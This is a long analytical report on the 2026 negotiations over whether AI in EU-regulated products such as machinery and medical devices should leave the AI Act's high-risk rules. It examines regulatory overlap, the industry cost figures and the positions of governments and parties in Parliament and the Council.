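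2. **Work out who is responsible.** If the manufacturer sells the robot and the software together under its own name, it has the provider's duties, even if another firm wrote the software. The artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) takes manufacturers through this question.
3. **Meet both sets of requirements.** Machinery law deals with matters such as guards, emergency stops and the reliability of the controls. The AI Act adds requirements for the software, including representative training data, automatic logs and a suitable level of accuracy. The manufacturer may combine the paperwork and use one risk management system for both.
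4. **Get the robot assessed.** The manufacturer follows the procedure in the machinery law, and the assessment also covers the AI requirements. A machinery notified body can do all of it, but only if an authority has confirmed that it also meets certain conditions in the AI Act.
5. **Follow up after the sale.** The manufacturer monitors how the vision system performs and reports serious incidents. The furniture factory has duties as well. It must use the robot according to the instructions and put competent people in charge of overseeing the AI.

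If the training images rarely showed a person crouching, the software will recognise people who walk up to the arm but may miss someone who has bent down to pick up a screw. Under Section A, the manufacturer has to examine whether its data fits the conditions in which the robot will work, and the notified body can ask to see the evidence. A good assessor has a fair chance of finding the problem before anyone gets hurt.

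If the machinery law were in Section B on the same terms as the law on cars, step 1 would have the same result, since Article 6(1) still applies. But the manufacturer would have to meet only the machinery rules until the Commission added AI requirements to them. Those rules still require the manufacturer to assess the risks and make the robot safe, so an experienced notified body might ask about crouching workers anyway. But the notified body could not point to a specific legal requirement for representative data. If it tested the robot only with people standing up, the fault could go unnoticed. The factory would have no duties under Article 26 of the AI Act, though ordinary workplace safety law would still apply.

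Parliament's version falls between these two. The training-data requirement would count as a machinery requirement if it is "relevant", as it surely is for a camera that has to recognise people. The notified body could therefore ask for the evidence in its normal machinery assessment, without separate approval under the AI Act. After the sale, the steps would be much the same as for cars, with machinery and workplace law replacing the AI Act's duties.

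### What differs for a diagnostic device

Software that looks for tumours in scans, for example, can be a medical device in its own right. The AI Act then treats it as high-risk if the law on medical devices requires an outside check, which depends on the device's risk class. The software does not also have to be a safety component. Manufacturers can generally assess devices in the lowest class themselves, but software that informs a diagnosis normally falls into a higher class and needs a notified body. In-vitro diagnostic devices have a separate law with its own classes. The Commission's draft guidelines give manufacturers limited help here because they do not specify types of device, as a lawyer points out in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

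The robot can injure someone directly, whereas the software can cause harm by giving a doctor a wrong answer. If its training data contained few scans of dark-skinned patients or young women, it might miss more tumours in those groups while its average accuracy still looked good. The AI Act's data requirements address this problem directly. Medical device law requires clinical evaluation, which could reveal the same weakness if the manufacturer breaks down the results by group.

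For medical devices, a move to Section B would change the manufacturer's duties after the sale less than it would for the robot. The device laws already require manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents. Even under Section A, the only additional reports that Article 73 of the AI Act requires from them are therefore about breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to IPN, Parliament's version would have meant that the AI, too, was assessed mainly under the device laws.

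Some medical software is high-risk by both routes. For example, a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first is listed in Annex III and can also be a medical device. Article 2(2) of Parliament's draft would exempt AI that is high-risk because of a product law from most of the Act, but it does not make clear whether the exemption covers AI that is also high-risk because of its use. A manufacturer could claim the exemption, and a patient's lawyer could argue that Annex III still applies in full.

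## Did the AI Act regulate these products twice?

Under Section A, a manufacturer of robots or medical devices would have to follow both the law covering its products and the AI Act's high-risk rules. On 12 March 2026, industry associations complained of "a double or even triple layer of regulation" in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), addressed to Parliament and the Council, and asked for these products to be moved to Section B. Opponents of the move, including three governments, doctors, consumer groups and testing companies, replied that product laws contain so little about AI that there was hardly anything to duplicate.

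Some parts of the complaint are sounder than others. According to the industry, the manufacturer of the robot arm with the safety camera would face two sets of requirements, two sets of paperwork and two assessments, perhaps by two notified bodies.

### Do the laws require the same things?

The overlap is clearest in a manufacturer's general duties. Medical device law already requires risk management, clinical evaluation, a quality management system and monitoring after sale, as DIGITALEUROPE points out in its question-and-answer paper of 9 April. Machinery law covers risk assessment and the reliability of automated equipment. The AI Act also has rules on most of these subjects.

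But two laws can deal with the same subject and require different things. This is the main argument of *Simplification Without Deregulation*, a "non-paper" (an informal position paper) by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain. The three governments opposed both the move to Section B and a broad *lex specialis* clause, under which compliance with a product law would count as compliance with the AI Act wherever the two had "the same objectives". For example, both laws that apply to a robot are meant to keep workers safe, but they may not both require the manufacturer to check the training data.

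The three governments think the Machinery Regulation lacks the AI Act's provisions on training data, adversarial attacks (deliberate attempts to make an AI system fail), human oversight and incident handling. Their annex only partly supports this. It compares the two laws' rules on quality management but has no entries on attacks or oversight.

| Subject | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
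| Training data | No rule on whether the data is representative. For some sensor-controlled machines, the technical file must describe the data and the testing | The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the quality system must cover data management |
| Adversarial attacks | Safety controls must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard | The provider must also guard against attacks specific to AI, such as manipulated training data |
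| Human oversight | It must always be possible to correct a self-evolving machine to keep it safe | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much and override it |
| Incidents | The manufacturer must correct a product that breaks the rules, and inform the authorities if it is dangerous | The provider must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

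The three governments are right about training data. Only the AI Act has a specific rule that an assessor could cite if they suspected that the robot's camera missed crouching workers.

The gap is narrower for attacks. If someone wears a jacket printed with a pattern that makes the camera overlook them, machinery law arguably covers this already, as a malicious attempt to defeat a safety control. The AI Act also covers attacks that a machinery engineer might not think of, such as tampering with the training images before the robot is built. Similarly, machinery law has a basic rule on oversight, and the AI Act has a more detailed one.

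The duties on incidents have different triggers. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must act when it has reason to believe that its product breaks the rules. Under the AI Act, it must report when someone was seriously hurt and the AI system probably contributed, even if it thinks the product complies.

The annex also contrasts machinery law's quality rules, which it describes as rules for manufacturing, with the AI Act's rules for developing AI. It overstates the contrast, because full quality assurance, the procedure it cites from the Machinery Regulation, also covers a product's design. But a factory's quality system mainly ensures that every robot matches the approved design. If that design includes a camera that misses crouching workers, every robot will have the same fault.

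The three governments also write that product laws on machinery and medical devices predate AI as a subject of regulation, which is wrong for machinery. The Commission proposed the Machinery Regulation on the same day in April 2021 as the AI Act, and the regulation requires stricter checks for safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour. TÜV AI.Lab found that eleven of the twelve laws in Section A contain no requirements specific to AI, and the Machinery Regulation is presumably the exception.

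Some campaigners went further than the three governments. BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which four organisations signed a week after the failed session, argues that there is "no duplication to streamline because there is no equivalence to begin with". This does not follow, because a company that must run a risk management process under two laws duplicates some work even if one law requires more.

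The overlap is larger for medical devices. HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sent on 8 April by 32 organisations including doctors' and hospital associations, replies that, according to official guidance on the two laws, device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. This is a fair point about risks such as a tumour-detection program working badly for some groups of patients, but it is less relevant to quality management, where device manufacturers already have heavy duties.

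DIGITALEUROPE also complains that the two laws conflict on medical devices. When a manufacturer updates a tumour-detection program, it must decide whether the update is a "significant change" under device law and a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. The answers may differ, which is a problem for manufacturers that update their software often.

DIGITALEUROPE also sees a conflict over risk, but exaggerates it. The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while device law accepts a risk that the benefit to patients justifies. However, the AI Act also allows residual risks that the provider can judge acceptable, and device law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. A manufacturer can lower the rate of missed tumours as far as the technology allows, and then show that the remaining risk is acceptable because the program finds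 many tumours that doctors would miss.

### Does the manufacturer need two files and two assessments?

Parliament and Council foresaw this problem when they negotiated the original Act, and they included several tools against duplication:

- Under Article 8(2), a manufacturer may build the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures that its product law already requires.
- Article 9(10) lets it make AI risk management part of the risk management it runs under another EU law.
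- Article 11(2) requires a single set of technical documentation for a product in Section A.
- Article 17(3) lets it add the AI Act's rules on quality management to the quality system it already has under its product law.
- Under Article 43(3), it follows the assessment procedure in its product law, and that assessment then includes the AI requirements.

The robot's manufacturer writes one technical file, with extra chapters on topics such as the camera's training data, so the complaint about two files is wrong.

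The complaint about two assessments is also mostly wrong, and DIGITALEUROPE's paper contradicts itself on this point. In one answer, the association writes that the manufacturer of an industrial robot must run two separate assessment procedures that "cannot be merged into one". Later it correctly explains that under Article 43(3) the manufacturer follows the procedure in its product law, with the AI requirements as part of it, and that one notified body may cover both sets of requirements.

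In its later answer, DIGITALEUROPE also makes its better argument, that combining procedures does not go far enough. A manufacturer that merges its two risk management processes saves some paperwork but still has to show that the merged process satisfies every paragraph of both laws. It may not leave out an AI Act requirement even if device law already covers it. A table of cross-references may be enough where the two laws match closely, but the manufacturer may have to do two analyses where they use different concepts, as they do for software updates.

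Finding a notified body is a more practical problem, because the bodies that assess medical devices need separate approval to cover the AI requirements. DIGITALEUROPE cites an estimate by TEAM-NB, the European association of these bodies, that only about 20 of 44 plan to apply for that approval. A manufacturer whose usual body is not among them would have to switch to another or hire a second one for the AI requirements, and so could have two assessors for one product.

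Moving device law to Section B would have ended this shortage, but only by dropping the extra check on whether the bodies understand AI. There was some reason for that check. Before the Commission proposed the Act, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues interviewed experts for it in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The experts reported that notified bodies seldom if ever did type examinations, which test the product itself, on medical products containing software, partly because they lacked the expertise.

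DIGITALEUROPE's remaining objection concerns manufacturers that may assess their own products because they follow harmonised standards. Article 43(3) lets them keep this option only if they also follow harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, that cover all the AI requirements for the system. If neither is available when the rules start to apply, the manufacturer of a toy with an AI safety component would need a notified body to assess a product that it could otherwise have assessed itself.

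This is a serious cost for a small toymaker. It is a new burden rather than a duplicate one, since no outside body would otherwise have checked the toy. How long the burden lasts depends on the standards. DIGITALEUROPE expects many of them not to be good enough to give a presumption of compliance. The first, EN 18286, would not be enough for the toymaker because it covers only quality management.

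### Would Section B have solved the problem?

DIGITALEUROPE proposed that the Commission write the AI requirements into each product law, which would have allowed changes that Articles 8(2) and 43(3) do not. The Commission could have dropped duties that repeated existing ones and replaced the AI Act's concepts with those of the product law. A device manufacturer would have had one test for software updates. The technical committees that write standards for machinery or medical devices could have adapted the general AI standards to their products.

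The weak point in this argument is the promise that only procedures would change. DIGITALEUROPE insists in its April paper that it is "not asking to remove any safety requirement", but its earlier proposals were looser. Its *Digital simplification package AI* (June 2025) proposed letting the Commission introduce AI requirements through product laws "when necessary". In March, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), still wrote in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that legislators could adjust the product laws to AI "if necessary", and that these sectors had raised no red flags so far. Under that approach, a manufacturer would have no AI-specific duties until somebody showed a need for them.

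Bonefeld-Dahl gives an example of the current rules deterring a company from using AI. Animals kept setting off the safety light barriers in a manufacturer's plant at night and stopping production. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, but abandoned it after looking at what the AI Act would require. The requirements on its list included more technical documentation, evidence about bias, penetration testing and monitoring after sale, as well as data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires.

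The example shows that the Act can stop a useful project, but it is poor evidence of duplication, because Bonefeld-Dahl does not say that machinery law already required any of these things. There is also good reason to check the training data for a camera that decides whether a person or a fox is in front of a machine, because the machine keeps running if the camera mistakes a crouching technician for an animal.

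Opponents also overstated their case in places. The three governments list registration in the EU database among the duties that would disappear in Section B, but the Act requires registration only for Annex III systems. According to the letter of 8 April, toys with AI safety components would lose their high-risk classification, but the classification rule in Article 6(1) applies to both lists. The three governments were right that the AI Act's rules on quality management and incident reporting would no longer have applied. Casovan reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that McNamara, Parliament's co-rapporteur, accepted the logic of reducing overlaps but warned that the result could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

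Opponents also argued that the move would replace one set of AI rules with twelve. The TÜV Association, which represents German testing companies, warned of a long regulatory vacuum and a patchwork of standards and procedures, according to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*. For example, a supplier that sells the same person-detecting camera to manufacturers of robots, lifts and cableways can design it to one set of AI requirements under the AI Act. If the Commission adapted those requirements separately in each product law, the supplier might need three versions of the documentation. By contrast, a manufacturer of a single kind of robot would rather have all its rules in one place.

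DIGITALEUROPE replies that cars and aircraft are already in Section B and that nobody complains of inconsistent rules there. But the Act sets no deadline for adding AI requirements to those laws, so there is little experience to judge from. A better reply is that Parliament's text would have barred the Commission from going beyond the AI Act when writing the product rules. That would have limited the differences between sectors, though the Commission could still have worded or reduced the requirements differently in each.

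Moving the laws would also have affected the late standards. According to Casovan, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the work on AI standards at CEN and CENELEC, hoped the rules on high-risk AI would not change structurally, because that would "invalidate some of the foundations" of several years' work. The three governments found it ironic that the Omnibus was supposed to give the standards bodies more time, while moving the laws would have required new standardisation work for each sector, with its own mandate and timetable. DIGITALEUROPE replied that sector committees could adapt the general standards, which suggests that much of the work would still have been usable. But twelve sets of adaptations would have taken time, and many of the same experts would presumably have had to write them.

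The three governments proposed narrower remedies. The Commission and the standards bodies would identify where the laws overlap, and legislators would amend only those points. A manufacturer would apply once for a single assessment under both laws. "Bridge" standards would set out when a product needs something from the AI Act that its own law does not already provide. These remedies fit the evidence better than moving all twelve laws at once, but they would have given manufacturers little relief in the short term, since nobody had written the bridge standards or agreed on the list of overlaps.

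Both sides had money at stake. DIGITALEUROPE notes that the certification industry would earn more from mandatory assessments, and two TÜV organisations and the TIC Council signed the letter of 8 April. DIGITALEUROPE's own members would save money if the assessments disappeared. Hospitals have duties under Article 26 as users of high-risk AI. Parliament's text would have removed those duties for AI in medical devices, but the hospitals' federation still asked legislators to keep Section A.

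### What the cost figures count

Industry groups supported the claim of double regulation with several large figures. They most often cited €319,000, which the joint statement gives as the initial cost for a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system, followed by up to €150,000 a year. The statement attributes the €319,000 to the Commission's original impact assessment.

The figure comes from Renda and colleagues' study, which supported that assessment. They started from one expert's estimates for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system, and assumed that half of the set-up and audit costs would be fixed while the other half would fall with the number of staff. For a company with 50 employees, the first year with one product came to between €216,000 and €319,000. This range includes €71,400 for a yearly audit and a person to maintain the system, so the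 joint statement's "initial" cost includes a year of running costs. Without those running costs, the upper end is about €247,000.

More importantly, the range applies to a company with no quality system. For a company of the same size that already has one, Renda and colleagues estimate €159,000 to €202,000. Device manufacturers must have such a system, and according to the three governments' annex, machinery law requires a form of quality system for series production. The industry cannot argue that the AI Act duplicates its existing quality systems and also count the cost of building one from nothing. Even the lower range is probably too high for these manufacturers. It includes €62,400 a year for staff to maintain the system, which Renda and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from normal business for such companies. Without that item, the range falls to roughly €97,000 to €140,000.

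The Commission had objected to this kind of number in 2021. Its staff said they had left the cost of a quality system out of the impact assessment because most companies that make AI systems already had one, and that including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

A basis for the €150,000 a year is harder to find. DIGITALEUROPE attributes the figure to the Commission's analysis, but Renda and colleagues put the yearly cost of maintaining the quality system at €71,400, less than half that.

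The joint statement also gives a figure of €600,000 "when including certification and staff costs", citing a German study. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI. (Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association.) Some companies expected to pay about €100,000 a year for compliance staff. One medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000. Legal technology companies, which sell software to lawyers, reported costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

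Bonefeld-Dahl's notes add these estimates up to €600,000, with €300,000 for yearly operating costs, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The estimates come from different companies in different industries, and two thirds of the total is yearly costs, although DIGITALEUROPE presents all of it as an initial cost. In its April paper, the association also writes that the figure rests on "Commission methodology". Only the medical company's €200,000 clearly concerns a product of the kind in dispute, and it is a single company's forecast, made before the standards existed.

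At the other extreme, the Commission estimated that the AI Act would add only 15 to 20% to existing assessment costs, or €23,850 to €40,400. These amounts are exactly 15% of €159,000 and 20% of €202,000, so the Commission seems to have started from Renda and colleagues' range for a company that already has a quality system. If so, it wrongly treated that range as existing costs. The study presents it as the cost of upgrading for the AI rules and bringing one AI product to market.

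The largest figure is €31 billion over five years, which DIGITALEUROPE describes as the burden of the "dual-track system" on 2.2 million European manufacturers. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gives the same figure as the cost of the whole proposed Act to the whole EU economy. It does not measure the cost of overlaps between the AI Act and product laws. DIGITALEUROPE does not name Mueller as its source, but the amount and period are identical, and both warn that compliance could take up to 40% of a small company's profits and cut AI investment by about a fifth.

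Mueller used data from a study by Renda and colleagues, and CEPS, the research institute that had led the study, objected within months. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that Mueller had probably applied a compliance cost of 17% to all AI spending, although the study had assumed that only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. The 17% also applied only to companies that met none of the requirements already, and most companies test their AI's accuracy without being legally required to. With both corrections, the study's yearly totals for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €4.4 billion, including conformity assessments. That forecast is out of date because companies have since invested far more in AI than anyone expected in 2021. A newer DIGITALEUROPE estimate, which Bonefeld-Dahl cites in the same article, puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion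 a year, or €16.5 billion over five years, about half the number in the headline.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| €319,000 | First year for a 50-person company with one product and no quality system, upper end | Renda and colleagues |
| €150,000 a year | Later yearly costs | Unclear; Renda and colleagues have €71,400 |
| €600,000 | Sum of estimates from different companies, most of it yearly | Kilian and colleagues |
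| €23,850–€40,400 | 15 to 20% on top of existing assessment costs | The Commission, apparently from Renda and colleagues' range |
| €31 billion | Five years of costs for all AI in the EU | Apparently Mueller |

None of these figures measures duplication. Apart from the Commission's percentage, they all estimate the cost of complying with the AI Act, including duties that no product law contains, such as checking that training data is representative. If DIGITALEUROPE is right that all those duties would have remained in Section B, most of the cost would have remained too. The negotiators in 2026 needed to know how much a company would save, or pay extra, if it combined the AI assessment with an existing one, but Renda and colleagues admitted that they did not know.

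### Which manufacturers had a case?

Manufacturers of medical devices had the strongest case. Device law already imposed most of the AI Act's general duties, and some concepts in the two sets of rules did not match. Manufacturers also faced a possible shortage of notified bodies. In December 2025 the Commission itself proposed moving the two laws on medical devices to Section B. The manufacturers' case was weakest on training data and bias, because device law has no explicit rules on these and a biased program can harm patients without anyone noticing.

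The claim was partly right for machinery. The Machinery Regulation already had rules on attacks and on self-evolving systems, so it overlapped with the AI Act in content as well as in procedure. But it had no comparable rule on training data, which matters a great deal for a camera that has to recognise people.

Manufacturers of toys, lifts, gas appliances and most other Section A products had much less reason to complain about duplication. Their laws overlapped with the AI Act mainly in general matters such as risk assessment and technical documentation, and the Act let them combine those. Their main worry was losing the option to assess their own products if the standards were late. More time would solve that problem without any change to Annex I.

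The legislators reached a similar view. In Recital 5 of the 2026 regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, they accept that product laws can "in certain cases" protect people as well as the AI Act does, or better. The new Article 2(13), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, therefore allows limits on individual AI Act requirements where a Section A law gives equivalent or higher protection. A device manufacturer's quality system might well meet that condition, but a product law without rules on training data could hardly replace those in Article 10.

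## Which governments, parties and companies wanted the exemption, and which opposed it?

The case for relief was strongest for medical devices and much weaker for toys or lifts, but industry associations and the European People's Party (EPP) wanted to move all twelve laws to Section B. The German government was mainly interested in industrial AI. Most other governments opposed the full move, and the Commission was divided.

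### Industry asks for the whole list

The campaign gained momentum in December 2025, when the Commission's health department proposed moving the two laws on medical devices. In *The Pandora box is officially open*, Laura Caroli recalls that when she warned former colleagues that the industry department might do the same for machinery, lifts and toys, they thought her somewhat alarmist. She soon learned that trade associations had already been lobbying for months to move the entire list. Caroli is not a neutral observer. She worked on the original Act as an adviser to Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

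The associations used the Commission's proposal as a precedent. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (16 February 2026) says the proposal "confirms what industry has long argued" and asks for the same treatment for comparable laws, naming those on machinery and radio equipment.

The German federations BDI and Bitkom signed the joint statement that DIGITALEUROPE published on 12 March, as did technology associations from Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Romania and Czechia. Ametic also signed, which is surprising because it represents technology companies in Spain, whose government became one of the main opponents of the move. ACEA's signature is surprising too, because it represents carmakers and the laws on motor vehicles were already in Section B.

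Caroli could not understand why industry wanted this. Companies had long supported harmonised standards because their own experts help write them, and she thought they were now asking the Commission to write the detailed rules instead. A member of the European committee on AI standards commented under her article that there was no real contradiction, because manufacturers could also help write the updated standards for their own sectors. The member also expected this process to take even longer than the existing one. If so, manufacturers would have gained more influence over the rules and more time before they applied.

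### How Parliament came to back the move

In Parliament, the proposal came from the centre-right EPP. Early in 2026, Kokalari and Axel Voss, who worked on the bill in the civil liberties committee, published amendments that would have moved the laws. Kokalari was later one of the two people who had to negotiate the proposal. She argued, in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, that Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products".

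Svenja Hahn, who followed the bill for the liberal group Renew in the internal market committee, supported the move. According to Caroli, she also proposed exempting all business-to-business AI from the Act, which would have gone much further than changing the lists of product laws. For example, a company that sells a CV-sorting program to employers could have escaped the Act, even though its program affects thousands of job applicants.

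The European Conservatives and Reformers, a group to the right of the EPP, wanted lighter rules for systems unrelated to safety. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* pointed out in February that the three groups together came close to a majority. Caroli did not expect the parties further to the right to disagree with them.

The Social Democrats and the Greens opposed the exemption. Benifei, one of Parliament's two chief negotiators on the original Act, objected that the change would create twelve compliance regimes. Kim van Sparrentak negotiated for the Greens in the internal market committee. In a press release the day after the failed session, *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), the Greens/EFA group accused the EPP of acting on orders from Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

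Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45. The EPP, Renew and the Conservatives together had fewer than the 361 members needed for a majority in the 720-seat Parliament, so at least 209 of the votes in favour must have come from other groups.

This is probably because the 569 members were voting on a package. It postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in four months, and banned "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also restored a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to abolish. A summary of the report by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) mentions the relief for AI in products in half a sentence, between simpler paperwork for medium-sized companies and the marking of AI-generated content. A Social Democrat who disliked the clause could still want the rest and hope the Council would remove the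 clause in the negotiations. The vote shows broad support for starting those negotiations, but is weak evidence that 569 members wanted to move the twelve laws.

McNamara, the other co-rapporteur, described the result as a compromise when the committees adopted it. He was glad that it was acceptable to "at least the centrist parties" and that it included the ban on nudifier apps. He did not praise the clause on products, and he had warned that reducing overlaps this way could turn into deregulation. In July, McNamara (2026) wrote in *Ireland's digital moment* that the Omnibus was essentially a response to a "stark, practical crisis" over technical standards. On that view, the bill's main purpose was the postponement, and the product clause was an addition. So one of Parliament's two negotiators had proposed the clause and the other had doubts about it, but the mandate committed both to defending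 it.

### Germany and the speech in Hanover

Merz publicly backed the exemption on 19 April, nine days before the trilogue, when he opened the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair. He promised to push for lighter EU rules on AI and, "where possible, to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", as translated in Daily Maverick (2026). The German Federal Government's official summary of the speech, *Hannover Messe creates solutions for the challenges of the future* (2026), covers his remarks on the benefits of AI in industry but leaves out this promise.

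heise online's *Chancellor Merz* reports that Merz argued the EU had planned the rules years ago without anticipating how widely companies would use AI. This is a reasonable criticism of the timing, but Parliament and the Council had thought about AI in industrial products, since they had given it its own route into the high-risk tier.

German manufacturers' associations had been asking for such a promise. Gunther Kegel, president of the electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, wanted the Act to become "more industry-friendly". The machine builders' association VDMA said the call came at exactly the right time, according to Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. It also welcomed Parliament's initiative and argued that the law already regulates machine safety strictly, including the use of AI. But the German Trade Union Confederation wrote to the federal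 labour minister on 23 March that the move would remove protection from people who work alongside machines, according to DIGITALEUROPE.

Merz's party belongs to the EPP, so the Greens' accusation about orders is at least conceivable. But the clause cannot have come from the speech, because Parliament had adopted it 24 days earlier. Germany had also been active in the Council for months, with a position paper on 23 October 2025 and written comments on 16 January.

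Merz did not say which of the twelve laws his promise covered, and "industrial AI" is not a legal category. A robot arm in a factory surely counts, but a talking doll or a program that looks for tumours probably does not. On 30 April, Markus Richter, a state secretary in the German digital ministry, recommended moving the industrial rules and leaving the rest in Section A, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament*. If Germany already held this position at the talks two days earlier, then even Parliament's most important ally among the governments wanted less than Parliament did.

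### Which governments were opposed?

No public document lists every government's position just before the talks. The evidence comes from several dates and sometimes concerns different questions.

| Date | Source | Governments named | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Digital Watch | Ten, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland | Wanted the overlap with machinery law clarified, and more realistic deadlines |
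| Undated, probably between 13 March and 17 April | Their joint paper | Denmark, Slovenia and Spain | Against moving the laws |
| 17 April | Note by the Council presidency | None | "No support in the Council" for moving all the laws |
| 5 May | Agence Europe | Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary | Against Parliament's proposal |

The list of 5 May is the fullest, but it dates from a week after the failed session, and Agence Europe presents the seven as examples. The best evidence from before the session is the presidency's note, the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Cyprus prepared it for the national ambassadors, drawing on a meeting of officials on 1 April and the governments' written comments. By mid-April Agence Europe had also seen a working document in which several countries strongly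 opposed the change, as *EU27 define their 'red lines' for negotiations with European Parliament* reported.

The table lists Spain as both a critic of the existing rules and an opponent of changing the lists, which are compatible positions. In February the ten governments, including Germany and Spain, agreed that manufacturers needed to know how the AI Act and machinery law fitted together, but they did not ask the EU to move machinery to Section B. By April, Germany and Spain disagreed about the remedy. In their later paper, Denmark, Slovenia and Spain proposed narrower remedies for the same problem, including the "bridge" standards. Óscar López, Spain's digital minister, said on 30 April that his country favoured simplification but not deregulation.

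Some governments also worried about time. In comments from late February, collected in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark wrote that a targeted extension of the deadlines should remain the main aim of the Omnibus. Finland opposed anything that would complicate the bill and delay its adoption until close to August. It gave new bans as an example, but changing the status of twelve product laws would surely complicate the bill more than a new ban.

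### The votes needed in the Council

The Council decides on a bill like this by qualified majority. At least 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. To block a decision on population grounds, at least four states that together have more than 35% of the population must withhold their support. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because the thresholds count all states, not just those that vote. A government that was unenthusiastic about Parliament's proposal could therefore help defeat it without openly opposing it.

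The seven governments on the list of 5 May represent about 22% of the EU's population, too little to block the proposal alone. If the other 20 states had all supported it, it would have passed with about 78%. But Germany would have needed the support of nearly all the larger states among them. If France, with about 15% of the population, had abstained, support would have fallen to about 63%, below the 65% required.

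Of the ten governments in the February appeal, those of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland together represent about 66% of the EU's population, just enough to pass the population threshold. But ten is five short of the number of governments required, and at least one of the ten, Spain, opposed the move.

Ambassadors rarely vote formally on a negotiating mandate. The presidency listens to each of them and judges whether there would be a qualified majority. When Cyprus wrote that there was "no support" for moving all twelve laws, it presumably meant that it saw no prospect of such a majority, rather than that none of the 27 governments was in favour. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, put it more mildly in its April bulletin, which longform.social quotes, saying that the exemption had met with "limited enthusiasm in the Council".

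### A divided Commission

The Commission does not vote in the Council, but its opinion affects how many governments must support an amendment. Under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council can amend a Commission proposal by qualified majority only if the Commission accepts the amendment. If the Commission does not accept it, the Council normally has to be unanimous.

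Parts of the Commission opposed moving the laws, according to DIGITALEUROPE's paper of 9 April. They argued that the Act was designed to apply the same rules to all sectors and that splitting it up would produce inconsistent standards. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, added that Article 8 already let manufacturers combine the two sets of rules. DIGITALEUROPE was summarising its opponents' arguments, but it had little reason to invent resistance in the Commission.

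Insisting on one set of rules for all sectors was hard to reconcile with the health department's December proposal to take medical devices out of those rules. The Commission as a whole had adopted that proposal and never withdrew it. In a June 2026 statement, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), the Commission supported avoiding unnecessary duplication and maintained that the finished Omnibus did not affect its plans for medical devices. The EPP and the industry associations could therefore present their demand as an extension of the Commission's own idea.

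### The ambassadors' meeting of 22 April

By 17 April the negotiators had agreed on most of the bill at technical level, and Cyprus asked the ambassadors how far it could go on the five political questions that remained. On AI in products, it offered Parliament a package that left all twelve laws in Section A:

- The Commission could limit individual AI Act requirements where a product law contained similar ones and protected people equally well.
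- The Commission would publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the procedures under the two laws.
- A new definition of "safety component" would reduce the number of high-risk systems.
- Manufacturers could leave out risks that their system obviously does not pose. The maker of a robot arm would not have to examine its effect on freedom of expression, for instance.
- Manufacturers would keep the choice of assessment procedure that their product law gives them.

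The presidency thought this met most of Parliament's concerns, but parts of the package offered less than they seemed to. The new definition mainly excluded convenience features, so the camera on the robot arm and a gas burner's control software would have remained high-risk. Manufacturers who wanted to assess their own products would still have had to wait for the delayed AI standards.

In case Parliament wanted more, Cyprus asked the ambassadors which of four options they could support.

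| Option | What it would add to the package |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | The "bridge" standards from the paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain |
| C | A clarification that certain risks, such as radio interference, do not make a component a safety component |
| D | The clarification in option C, and moving some laws, for example the one on machinery, to Section B |

Option D was close to what Richter later recommended. Cyprus had therefore identified machinery as a possible concession eleven days before the session and two days before Merz spoke in Hanover.

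The ambassadors did not take it up. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation*, reported the next morning that they largely opposed putting the AI rules into product laws but were flexible about which systems should count as high-risk. *Industrial AI* (2026), from the German news service Table.Media, reported that the governments had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and were deliberately heading for an open conflict with Parliament. "Any weakening" is probably an overstatement, since a narrower high-risk category would also weaken the rules. But both reports suggest that the presidency did not have enough support for option D.

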